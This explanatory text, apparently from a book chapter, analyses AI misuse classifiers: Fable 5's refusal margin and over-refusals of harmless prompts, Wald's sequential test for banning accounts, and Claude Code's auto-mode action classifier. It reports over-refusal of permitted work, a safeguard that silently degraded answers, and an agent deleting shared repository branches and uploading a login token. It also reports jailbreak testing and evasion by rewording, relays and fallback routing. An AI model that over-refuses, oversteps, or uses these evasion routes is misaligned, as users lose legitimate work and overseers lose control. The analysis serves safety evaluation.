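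Anthropic uses the same diagram to grade successful attacks, or jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets a request inside the safety margin past the classifier, and such a request is very unlikely to do harm. A more serious one unlocks a specific harmful behaviour. The worst kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, and no margin helps much against it. In Anthropic's view, the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were all minor.

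The diagrams make the classifier look better than it is because they arrange requests by how harmful they really are, which puts every false alarm close to the boundary, next to something dangerous. A real classifier sorts requests by score, and some scores are wrong. The day after the launch, Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that customers were complaining about refusals of harmless questions. A greeting is not a borderline case, so blocking one is an ordinary error rather than part of a deliberate safety margin.

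### Threshold, curve or definition

A company can reduce its false alarms in several ways, and a headline such as "85% fewer" does not reveal which it used.

A developer that wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold and accept more misses, or retrain the classifier to get a better ROC curve. It can also change the definition of harmful. Some items that used to count as hits then count as harmless, and the system stops flagging them. The measured error rates may improve even if the classifier has not.

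As an invented example, suppose 600 of every 1,000 cyber flags are for people searching source code for vulnerabilities. If the company decides this is acceptable and stops flagging it, interventions fall by 60%. The hit rate doesn't fall, because the searches no longer count as harmful. Whether the change is safe depends on whether the new definition of harmful use is right.

| Date in 2026 | Reported effect | What changed |
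|---|---|---|
| 9 June, launch | Under 5% of sessions diverted | Wider definition and lower threshold than for earlier models |
| 1 July, new cyber classifier | One technique blocked in over 99% of cases, more false alarms in coding | Retraining, with more flagging overall |
| 7 August, new biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology diversions | Narrower definition and retraining |
| 1 September, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users | Narrower definition, with the threshold still low |

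The July classifier caught more of one behaviour but raised more false alarms elsewhere, which does not show that the curve as a whole rose. Anthropic describes that behaviour as a borderline case involving only routine defensive work, so the update also expanded, to some extent, what the system was supposed to stop.

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail, sought comments from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moved to the right, which on its own would mean a higher threshold and more misses. In the text, Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless from dual-use questions. Both changes may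 have occurred, but the announcement doesn't include the hit rates on the same test set before and after the update that would be needed to separate their effects.

Fable 5.1 is the clearest case of a new definition. After the July return, Anthropic published four categories of cyber use: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block everything in the first two. They also blocked much of the third, which overlapped with the margin and included finding vulnerabilities that other tools could already find. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, because people who have the source code are more often defenders. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to be studying. According to the system card, the revised policy also led to fewer blocks on secure coding, patching and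 incident response. Anthropic still kept a wide margin because the model is more skilled, so Fable 5.1's safeguards trigger more often than those of the less capable Opus 5. This is consistent with the cost rule, since the same miss does more damage when the model is better at hacking.

### A cheaper false alarm

What happens after a flag matters as much as the threshold. A harmless user who is flagged gets nothing if the system refuses, but loses only the difference between the two models' answers if a weaker model responds instead. Anthropic calls this fallback a far better experience than an outright refusal.

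The effect on the threshold is easy to derive. Let $v_F$ and $v_O$ be the value to a harmless user of an answer from Fable and from Opus, and let $h_F$ and $h_O$ be the harm that a malicious user could do with each. For a request with probability $p$ of being malicious, diverting it loses $(1-p)(v_F - v_O)$ on average and prevents $p\,(h_F - h_O)$ of harm. It is worth doing when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \ge \frac{v_F - v_O}{h_F - h_O}$$

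When a system refuses flagged requests, $v_O$ and $h_O$ are both zero. Suppose that Fable's answer is worth 10 units to a harmless user and would do 1,000 units of harm if given to a malicious one. The system should then flag requests that have at least about a 1% probability of being malicious. If Opus answers flagged requests instead, and its answer is worth 8 units and does no harm, a false alarm loses the harmless user only 2 units, and the threshold drops to about 0.2%. Smaller losses from false alarms justify more of them, which is part of the reason Anthropic could set such a wide margin.

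The threshold also depends on how much of the harm Opus could do itself. If Opus could do half of it, diverting prevents only half as much harm, and the threshold goes back up to 0.4%. If Opus could do all of it, there is no reason to divert anything. This was roughly the situation with the Amazon report. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and other weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By the formula, a miss of this kind added almost no harm. Anthropic still trained a classifier to stop it and accepted more false alarms, because the last such miss had taken its best models off the market for nearly three weeks. For the company, the harm from a miss included what the government might do in response.

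The harm that counts is what the model adds to what people can already get elsewhere, and this shrinks over time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, as an example. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before anyone else could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A threshold that was right at a model's launch may therefore be too strict a year later, even if the model and its users haven't changed.

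The effect of diverting a request depends on the product. In the Claude apps, Opus answers automatically and the user gets a notice. The API that other companies build on blocks the request by default and gives a reason, and developers have to set up the fallback themselves. Without that fallback, a false alarm still leads to a refusal, possibly in the middle of a long automated task. The same scores and threshold therefore have stricter effects for these customers.

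One safeguard originally made Fable 5's answers less useful to people using it to develop competing frontier models, without telling them. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If so, an affected organisation with average traffic would have about 30% of its requests degraded. The developer Clay Merritt complained that the model "silently sabotages its answers".

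Keeping a safeguard secret helps against adversaries, who can't tell which attempts worked, but it also makes each false alarm much more harmful. A user who doesn't know about a block won't know to rephrase, complain or switch to another product. They may spend days on bad advice, and Anthropic never gets the complaint that would reveal its mistake. By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had changed this safeguard into a visible fallback to Opus, like the others.

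### Different thresholds for vetted users

A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems, may type the same request as a criminal hacker. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with whose authorisation. The text of the request contains neither, so no amount of retraining on text will help a classifier tell the two apart. The same problem arises in biology. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

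Verifying users supplies the missing information by splitting the population into groups with different base rates. Suppose that one request in 10,000 from the public is malicious, that vetting reduces this to one in a million, and that a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The required likelihood ratio is then about 1 for the public and about 100 for the vetted group, so the vetted group's threshold should be much higher. With the classifier from the first section, which has a d′ of 2, the false-alarm rate would be 16% for the public and 0.05% for the vetted group. False alarms also harm a vaccine researcher more than a curious student, which is another reason to raise the vetted group's threshold.

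Anthropic runs several such programmes. It released Mythos 5 first, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to partners in Project Glasswing, its scheme for defenders of critical software. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals more permissive biology safeguards, and the Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic recommended Opus 5 for that work. The exemptions are specific to a subject. At the launch, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for biologists but keep the cyber ones. This makes sense because vetting someone as a virologist is weak evidence about whether they are interested in hacking.

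Vetting has to happen outside the conversation, because anyone can type a claim of authorisation, and the system card for Fable 5.1 reports that the underlying model accepts such claims without being able to verify them somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Even with proper vetting, the base rate can rise later. A permissive account is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one, which is a reason to steal it or apply under false pretences. If the vetted group's base rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, its high threshold will be wrong by a factor of ten, and the classifier's scores will not reveal the error.

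### Sessions, requests and products

Anthropic's "under 5%" figure is the share of sessions with at least one diversion, which can correspond to very different rates per request. If every session has 20 requests and 5% of sessions are affected, the rate could range from one request in 400, if each affected session has only one diversion, to one in 20, if every request in those sessions is diverted.

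Longer sessions are also more likely to include a false alarm. If each request has an independent 0.26% chance of one, about 5% of 20-request sessions will have at least one, as will about 40% of 200-request sessions. Someone who runs a coding agent all day will therefore see far more interruptions than someone who asks a few questions, even with the same classifier and threshold. In practice, false alarms cluster, because people who work on sensitive subjects set off the classifier repeatedly and most people never do. An average of 5% of sessions could mean almost no diversions for most users and near-constant ones for a microbiologist.

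The 60% figure for Fable 5.1 is the drop in interventions per session, which doesn't measure how many people are interrupted. If each affected session used to have five interventions and now has two, interventions fall by 60%, but just as many people are interrupted.

The August figure of 85% applies only to biology diversions. Its effect on total diversions depends on the share that were about biology, which will differ between products. If biology accounted for 80% of diversions in a chat app, total diversions there would fall by 68%. If it accounted for 10% in a coding tool, the total would fall by 8.5%, and users might not notice.

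### The case against the margin

The critics' best evidence concerns work that Anthropic considers harmless. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 diverted his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic tasks. Anthropic lists incident response and log analysis as benign uses, which the classifiers are not intended to block, so these were false alarms by the company's own definition. They also affected defenders, whom the safeguards are supposed to protect.

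*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. In a small informal test, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions. These results are consistent with the figure of under 5% of sessions, because test questions contain far more science and code than ordinary conversation does, but they show that an average over all users is a poor guide to the rate for a particular kind of work.

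False alarms also hurt Anthropic. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Anthropic had expected such complaints. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management there, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew it would block some harmless requests at first and was working on improvements. In its August announcement, Anthropic argued that a very broad classifier allowed it to release Fable 5 at once and refine the safeguards afterwards, instead of delaying the model for everybody by weeks or months.

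This is a mostly convincing defence of the launch. If Anthropic had waited, biologists would have been using Opus 4.8 in June anyway, so the diversion took little from them and let everyone else have the better model sooner. The defence works less well for a security analyst whose session switches models halfway through a task, or for a developer whose request fails outright. Because the argument is about timing, it also weakens the longer the margin lasts. In August, Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

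The August result suggests that most of the original biology diversions had prevented very little harm, since a rewritten constitution removed 85% of them within two months and still caught the harmful requests. Anthropic would answer that it could not have known in June which diversions those were.

### Hit rates without a miss rate

Anthropic has published several hit rates from tests, none of which is a miss rate for real traffic.

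On ExploitBench, a set of hacking tasks, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. With three misses in 410 runs, the true miss rate could be up to about 2%, or higher if repeated runs on the same task tend to fail together. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, so the hit rate per request would be much lower than the rate per run. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" its own collection of harmful cyber requests, meaning that they catch practically all of them. That collection can therefore no longer measure how often the classifiers miss harmful requests.

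Tests with attackers are more informative. When the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1, the attacker obtained useful information for two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. By the rule of three from the section on sepsis, none in 100 is compatible with a success rate of up to 3%. Outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours testing the original Fable 5 in a paid competition without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out. It says it aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect an attacker before the attack is in wide use. Detection depends partly on judging accounts over time.

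*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate method that looks for misuse after the event, in which Fable 5 reviews its own conversation after each response. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between two classifiers, so they exclude harm that both miss. Since June, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Anthropic also keeps all traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, which would allow it to audit a sample of what the classifiers let through.

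Without a miss rate, an outsider can't calculate how much worse than a false alarm a miss was assumed to be when the margin was set, but can calculate how much worse it would have to be to justify the margin. Suppose the wide margin diverts an additional 4% of sessions, nearly all of them harmless. In a million sessions, that is about 40,000 false alarms. If the margin catches one additional harmful session, it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 40,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If it catches 100, a miss need only be 400 times as bad.

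A ratio of 40,000 diversions to one additional hit can be justified if each diversion costs little. If getting an answer from Opus instead of Fable costs the average user the equivalent of ten cents, 40,000 diversions cost $4,000, which is very little to pay for stopping one serious cyberattack. It would be too much to pay for stopping a student's clumsy experiment, or something any other model would have done just as well. So an outsider most needs to know how many harmful requests fall inside the margin and what they would have led to. Anthropic may not know this either, because it diverts those requests and seldom learns what the person had in mind.

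## Judging an account from many flagged requests

Many users send hundreds of requests, and a provider that looks at a user's requests together can sometimes judge the account far more confidently than it could judge any single request.

One flag is weak evidence of misuse. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, and that a classifier flags 10% of a misuser's requests and 1% of everyone else's. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the odds of misuse from about 1:10,000 to 1:1,000. Banning accounts on the basis of one flag would therefore ban about a thousand ordinary users for each misuser.

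Harmful work can also consist of requests that each look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a self-identified procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to evade European export controls on goods for Russian defence customers. The requests were for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic concedes that each one seemed mundane.

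Looking at the whole account helps most against people who keep trying. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that a monitor for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulation. The test didn't count users who reword a blocked prompt and try again. If each rewording had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, someone who tried 50 times would have nearly an even chance of succeeding. Their account would also have about 50 blocked requests, which hardly anyone accumulates by accident.

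### OpenAI's published process

OpenAI says it sorts developers' requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the high-risk requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

The outline doesn't give a number for "repeatedly" or mention the organisation's size, which ought to matter because, at a 1% false-alarm rate, a company that sends a million harmless requests a day collects 10,000 flags. The warning period helps because it gives a developer with one bad customer a week to find and remove them, so flags that continue afterwards are stronger evidence than the ones before.

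Developers can also attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stands for one end user. OpenAI can then delay that user's answers while it runs more checks or, when it is highly confident of a violation, block the identifier from its models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists further steps, including extra monitoring, stricter blocking, an invitation to apply for verified access, loss of biology or cyber capabilities, suspension and a ban. OpenAI may also notify the police in egregious cases, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. Under the cost rule, each step has its own threshold because each would do a different amount of harm to an innocent user, so a 1% chance of misuse might justify closer monitoring but not a call to the police.

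One of these steps, switching an account to a stricter boundary, can distort the evidence. OpenAI can do this with GPT-6 Astra for accounts it considers higher risk, and the model then refuses a wider range of dual-use requests. The same behaviour therefore produces more refusals. Anyone who counted these as new evidence, at the old likelihood ratio, would be counting the earlier suspicion twice.

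### The biology monitors

OpenAI screens for biological threats in two stages. A fast topic classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then classifies each response against a list of threats. The OpenAI system card for GPT-5 gives three main categories: weaponisation, which has hardly any legitimate use; high-risk dual use, such as practical help with modifying or growing a virus; and low-risk dual use, such as general explanations.

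| Model | Test | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Reasoning monitor, hard cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Both stages together, biology | 94.8% | Not given |

OpenAI took the GPT-5 figures from ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that used the same monitors. It says it favoured a high hit rate even though this would sometimes block safe uses. The hard cases included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so the reasoning monitor probably does better on ordinary traffic.

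Neither precision figure is enough to determine how much a flag should count against an account, because precision depends on the share of test cases that were harmful. A flag from the reasoning monitor had a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 if half of the hard cases were harmful, but about 16 if a tenth were.

The GPT-5.6 results suggest that when a check of the prompt misses a harmful conversation, a check of the model's output is more likely to miss it too. OpenAI reports that the system caught 87.7% of harmful biology cases from the prompt, 89.7% from the output and 94.8% overall. Assuming "overall" means that at least one check caught the case, the two checks together missed 5.2% of cases, whereas they would have missed about 1.3% if their errors were independent. For cybersecurity the figures are 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%, so the prompt check added less than one percentage point to what the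 output check caught.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's reasoning monitor as comparable to GPT-5.5's. The card also reports an outside test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous family. But the share of benign requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. On the bell-curve assumption, d′ went from about 2.7 to 2.6, so nearly all of this change seems to come from a lower threshold rather than better discrimination. A refusal also became weaker evidence about the user, since its likelihood ratio fell from about 66 to 18.

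### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, a method for accumulating this kind of evidence and deciding when to stop. He designed it for factory inspectors, who test items one at a time until a batch is clearly good or bad.

To apply the test to an account, the provider starts a running total at 1 and, after each request, multiplies it by the likelihood ratio for that outcome, flagged or unflagged. With the rates above, a flag multiplies the total by 0.10/0.01 = 10, and an unflagged request multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so about 24 unflagged requests cancel one flag. The provider acts against the account if the total reaches an upper bound $A$, clears the account if the total falls to a lower bound $B$, and keeps monitoring otherwise.

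The bounds follow from the two error rates the provider will tolerate. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of acting against an ordinary user and $\beta$ the chance of clearing a misuser. Every sequence of requests that ends at the upper bound is at least $A$ times as probable from a misuser as from an ordinary user. Adding up all such sequences gives $1-\beta$ for misusers and $\alpha$ for ordinary users, so $1-\beta \ge A\alpha$. The same argument at the lower bound gives $\beta \le B(1-\alpha)$. Treating both as equalities,

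$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

These are slightly approximate, because the total can jump past a bound instead of landing on it. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

The formulas don't include the base rate, so the provider has to account for it when choosing $\alpha$. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to misusers. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 10%, which are ordinary values in statistics, $A$ is 18, and the provider catches about 90 misusers but bans about 50,000 innocent people. With $\alpha$ at one in a million, $A$ is 900,000, and the provider still catches about 90 misusers but bans only about one innocent person. The lower $\alpha$ makes the test slower, and a misuser now sends roughly 90 requests on average before it ends.

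The next table shows how quickly the evidence grows over 100 requests, again starting from odds of 1 to 10,000.

| Flags in 100 requests | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 1 to 12.5 million |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1 to 9,400 |
| 7 | 1,400 | 1 to 7 |
| 10 | 1.9 million | 188 to 1 |

The last row comes from $10^{10} \times (0.90/0.99)^{90}$. Replacing an unflagged request with a flagged one multiplies the odds by 11. One flag in 100 requests is good evidence of innocence because that is the rate expected of an ordinary user.

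A provider should not clear an account for good, as a factory can with a batch of parts, because the account's owner can sell it or change plans. A misuser could also lower the total in advance by sending harmless requests. One remedy is never to let the total fall below 1, though someone who spaces out the flagged requests widely enough can still avoid a ban. With that rule, any ordinary account will also cross the upper bound if the provider watches it for long enough, so the provider has to limit wrongful bans per year, not per account.

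### The virologist

Odds of 188 to 1 may not be enough to ban somebody, because the calculation allows for only two kinds of user and a virologist fits neither. The classifier may flag 10% of a virologist's requests too, since they are about viruses.

Suppose the million accounts include 1,000 virologists as well as the 100 misusers. If 10% of each group's requests are flagged, about 13% of each group will have exactly ten flags in 100 requests, or 13 misusers and 132 virologists. Almost no one else will have that many. The odds that an account with ten flags belongs to a misuser are therefore about 1 to 10. The first calculation's 188 to 1 was too high by a factor of nearly 2,000.

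Collecting more requests doesn't help distinguish a misuser from a virologist, because both trigger flags at the same rate. After 10,000 requests, the provider can be certain that the account isn't an ordinary one, but the odds that it belongs to a misuser rather than a virologist are still 1 to 10. Testing the classifier on a representative sample of users wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because the virologists raise the average false-alarm rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

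False alarms also cluster within a single person's work. A researcher whose experiment keeps failing may ask ten versions of one question in an afternoon. If the first flag makes the other nine nearly certain, all ten provide little more evidence than one, so their combined likelihood ratio is near 10 instead of the ten billion that multiplying would give. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if, among users of the same kind, each new request is independent of the earlier ones.

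The solution is to use evidence that distinguishes misusers from virologists, such as the type of request flagged. OpenAI's weaponisation category includes requests for help evading DNA suppliers' screening, which a virologist has little reason to make. If 1 in 100 requests from misusers were of this type, but only 1 in 100,000 from virologists, a single such flag would raise the odds that an account belongs to a misuser from 1:10 to 100:1. Another hundred flags about growing viruses would be far less informative. Verified access is also useful because it provides evidence about who the person is.

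### One account, many people

Wald's test also assumes that an account is one person. Anthropic's report describes an account that turned out to be a reseller's relay. Its more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour.

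When many customers share an account, its overall flag rate can hide a bad one. If one of twelve equally active customers draws flags on 10% of requests and the rest on 1%, the account's overall rate is 1.75%. That is below the 4% or so at which the evidence is neutral, so the test would usually clear the account. Safety identifiers address this, but OpenAI only recommends them, and a reseller who is evading controls has no reason to supply accurate ones.

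The opposite problem arises when one group uses several accounts. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was building software for attack drones, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. A ban can also erase an account's history of flagged requests, because the user can return with a new account. After Anthropic shut down another reseller platform in May 2026, the operator returned within days and soon had new subscriptions under new identities.

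### Anthropic's biology cases

Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. For biology, the company searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

The report describes five cases in detail, and flags played a small part in several of them. In the first, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated further because the project was to take place at a military research institute. The investigation led to a platform serving dozens of life scientists from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform's developer had set it up to send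 sensitive questions to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages about adapting bird flu to mammals. All the exchanges were with older, weaker models because the classifiers on the stronger ones block such work.

The smallpox-family application went through. It proposed deleting a viral gene to weaken the virus, though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or enhance that gene's function. The last two cases, on venoms and toxins, also proceeded largely unimpeded because the classifier is designed to keep novices from obtaining known weapons. Wald's test, applied to flags, would have cleared accounts like these.

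Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't be the only safeguard, because a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. The company also calls for evidence about accounts and institutions, and for enough stored data to investigate. Anthropic had such evidence in this case and still does "not assert that they intended harm". ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) reports that the company banned the accounts anyway.

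Even the researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so an honest answer about their intentions would have been misleading.

### What a hit rate means without the truth

OpenAI's 94.8% is the share of high-risk test conversations that the system caught. Experts decided which conversations counted as high risk by judging the text against a policy, so they could settle each case without knowing what anyone planned to do.

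Measuring a hit rate for accounts requires knowing which accounts belonged to misusers. Hired testers are one known group, though they are only posing as misusers. OpenAI reports that when Gray Swan's testers tried to get weapons information out of GPT-5, the safeguards blocked them on average every four messages. Someone with that flag rate would cross the 900,000 bound after about two dozen requests. But the testers had nothing to lose from being blocked, and a real misuser who fears a ban will be more careful. Anthropic similarly says that openly stated malice usually indicates an unsophisticated actor. A hit rate measured on testers, or on misusers who were caught, will therefore be too high for careful, sophisticated misusers, who matter most.

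A provider can instead ban people for something it can verify. Anthropic said it banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases because they had used Claude from unsupported regions. This is a sensible way to act without determining intent, and a reviewer can check whether the location finding was correct. But even if the provider got every location right, it would not learn from this how many of the banned people were dangerous, or how many dangerous people live in supported regions.

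### What an appeal adds

An appeal lets the user supply facts that the conversations lack, such as an employer, a laboratory's biosafety approval or the purpose of a project. For a virologist with ten flags, a letter from a university may change the estimated odds of misuse more than the whole chat history. Appeals also give the provider a few labeled examples of its mistakes.

Labels from appeals come from an unrepresentative group. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts, 200 users appeal and 150 win. If the reviewers are right, at least 15% of the bans were wrong. The true share could be as high as 95% if the 800 users who didn't appeal were all innocent, since innocent users may move to another company instead of appealing. Some users who win may also have forged the letter supporting their appeal. Nor can the provider use appeals to find harmful accounts it missed, because only banned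 users appeal.

Appeals help most when the provider can reverse the decision, but OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual safety identifier. It also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. A wrongly blocked virologist could lose access to the service permanently, so this kind of block needs a higher threshold than a temporary suspension.

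## Claude Code's classifier for agent actions

When a classifier wrongly blocks one step of an AI agent's work, the agent can often try a different step a few seconds later, whereas a wrongly banned virologist may never regain access. Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for permission before almost every edit or command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and some avoided them with an option named "dangerously skip permissions".

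In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic launched the mode in March 2026 with *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) and made it the default for most individual and team subscribers in August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version starts in auto mode on every plan.

The main danger is an agent that tries too hard. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, though it can also block actions prompted by an attacker's hidden instructions.

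### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude can read and search files freely, and it can edit files in the project folder, because version control lets the user review those edits. The classifier checks the rest, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and Claude's actions. It does not read Claude's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of the actions, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic also tried a version that read only the actions. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly asked for.

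Each check has up to two stages. A fast filter, instructed to "err on the side of blocking", gives a one-word answer. If the filter flags the action, the same model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before it decides. Auto mode blocks the action only if both stages flag it.

Claude then gets the denial, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to decide. At launch, reaching either limit ended a run if no user was present. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now says that Claude keeps working in an unattended run, though the action stays blocked.

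### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

Anthropic published these results in March:

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it is presumably an average over several runs. Somebody noticed each of the 52 cases, either because an employee refused the action or because a later review picked it out. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample and may be harder to recognise. Finding them would require auditing a sample of allowed actions, like the samples of unflagged patients in the section on sepsis.

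Adding the reasoning stage raises the threshold and also helps the system distinguish overeager actions from acceptable ones. On the bell-curve assumption, d′ is about 2.9 for the filter alone and about 3.6 for the two stages together. If Anthropic had only raised the filter's threshold until its false-alarm rate fell to 0.4%, the filter would have caught about 59% of the overeager actions, compared with 83% for the full system.

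It still loses hits. The hit rate falls by 10.4 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 8.1. With the symbols from the first section, the reasoning stage pays for itself if the misses it adds cost less than the false alarms it removes:

$$\pi \times 0.104 \times C_M < (1-\pi)\times 0.081 \times C_{FA}$$

$$\text{so}\quad \frac{C_M}{C_{FA}} < 0.78\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The two-stage design is the best of the three options over a very wide range of assumptions about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the design is best when a miss is between about 48 and 7,800 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the range is about 5 to 780. Below these ranges, the user would be better off with no classifier.

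Some real losses fall outside that range. If a false alarm wastes one minute and the base rate is 1 in 10,000, the reasoning stage is worth having only if a dangerous action does less harm than 7,800 wasted minutes, or 130 hours. Wiping a company's live database could easily do more harm than that. Such a company should use the filter alone if every false alarm wastes just one minute, but that stops being true when there are many false alarms.

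### Errors over a long session

An agent can take hundreds of actions in a session, so even small error rates add up. The next table assumes that 500 actions reach the classifier and that errors are independent.

| | No classifier | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of false alarms | 0 | 42.5 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 0% | nearly 100% | 87% |
| Chance that a dangerous action runs, if 1 in 10,000 is dangerous | 4.9% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
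| Chance that a dangerous action runs, if 1 in 1,000 is dangerous | 39% | 3% | 8% |

With the filter alone, the session would reach the limit of 20 denials after about 235 actions, and the user would have to answer requests again. With both stages, it would take about 5,000 actions for false alarms to reach that limit.

If a false alarm ended the session, 87% of these sessions would fail, which would make auto mode useless for long tasks. But Claude usually needs only one retry after a false alarm, so users may hardly notice two in a session. False alarms are similarly less disruptive in Claude Fable 5, because a weaker model answers the diverted questions.

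Retries give a dangerous action more chances to get through. If Claude responds to each denial by trying another dangerous version of the same step, and each version has an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 43% over three attempts and 98% over 20. These figures are probably too high, because each denial comes with an instruction to find a safer way, and a classifier that recognised the first version will probably recognise a similar one. They still show why a limit on denials has to be low to be much use.

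How often auto mode blocks something is poor evidence of how well it works. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a denial, and takes this as a sign that the classifier is "doing real work". That may be true, but if false alarms occur independently at a rate of 0.4%, they alone would produce a denial in 10% of sessions averaging about 26 checked actions.

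### What human approval catches

The classifier's 17% miss rate should be judged against how many dangerous commands the user would have stopped. Anthropic thinks auto mode is clearly better for people who had been skipping permissions, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every request carefully.

Few people seem to refuse dangerous commands when asked for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if they had approved it. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

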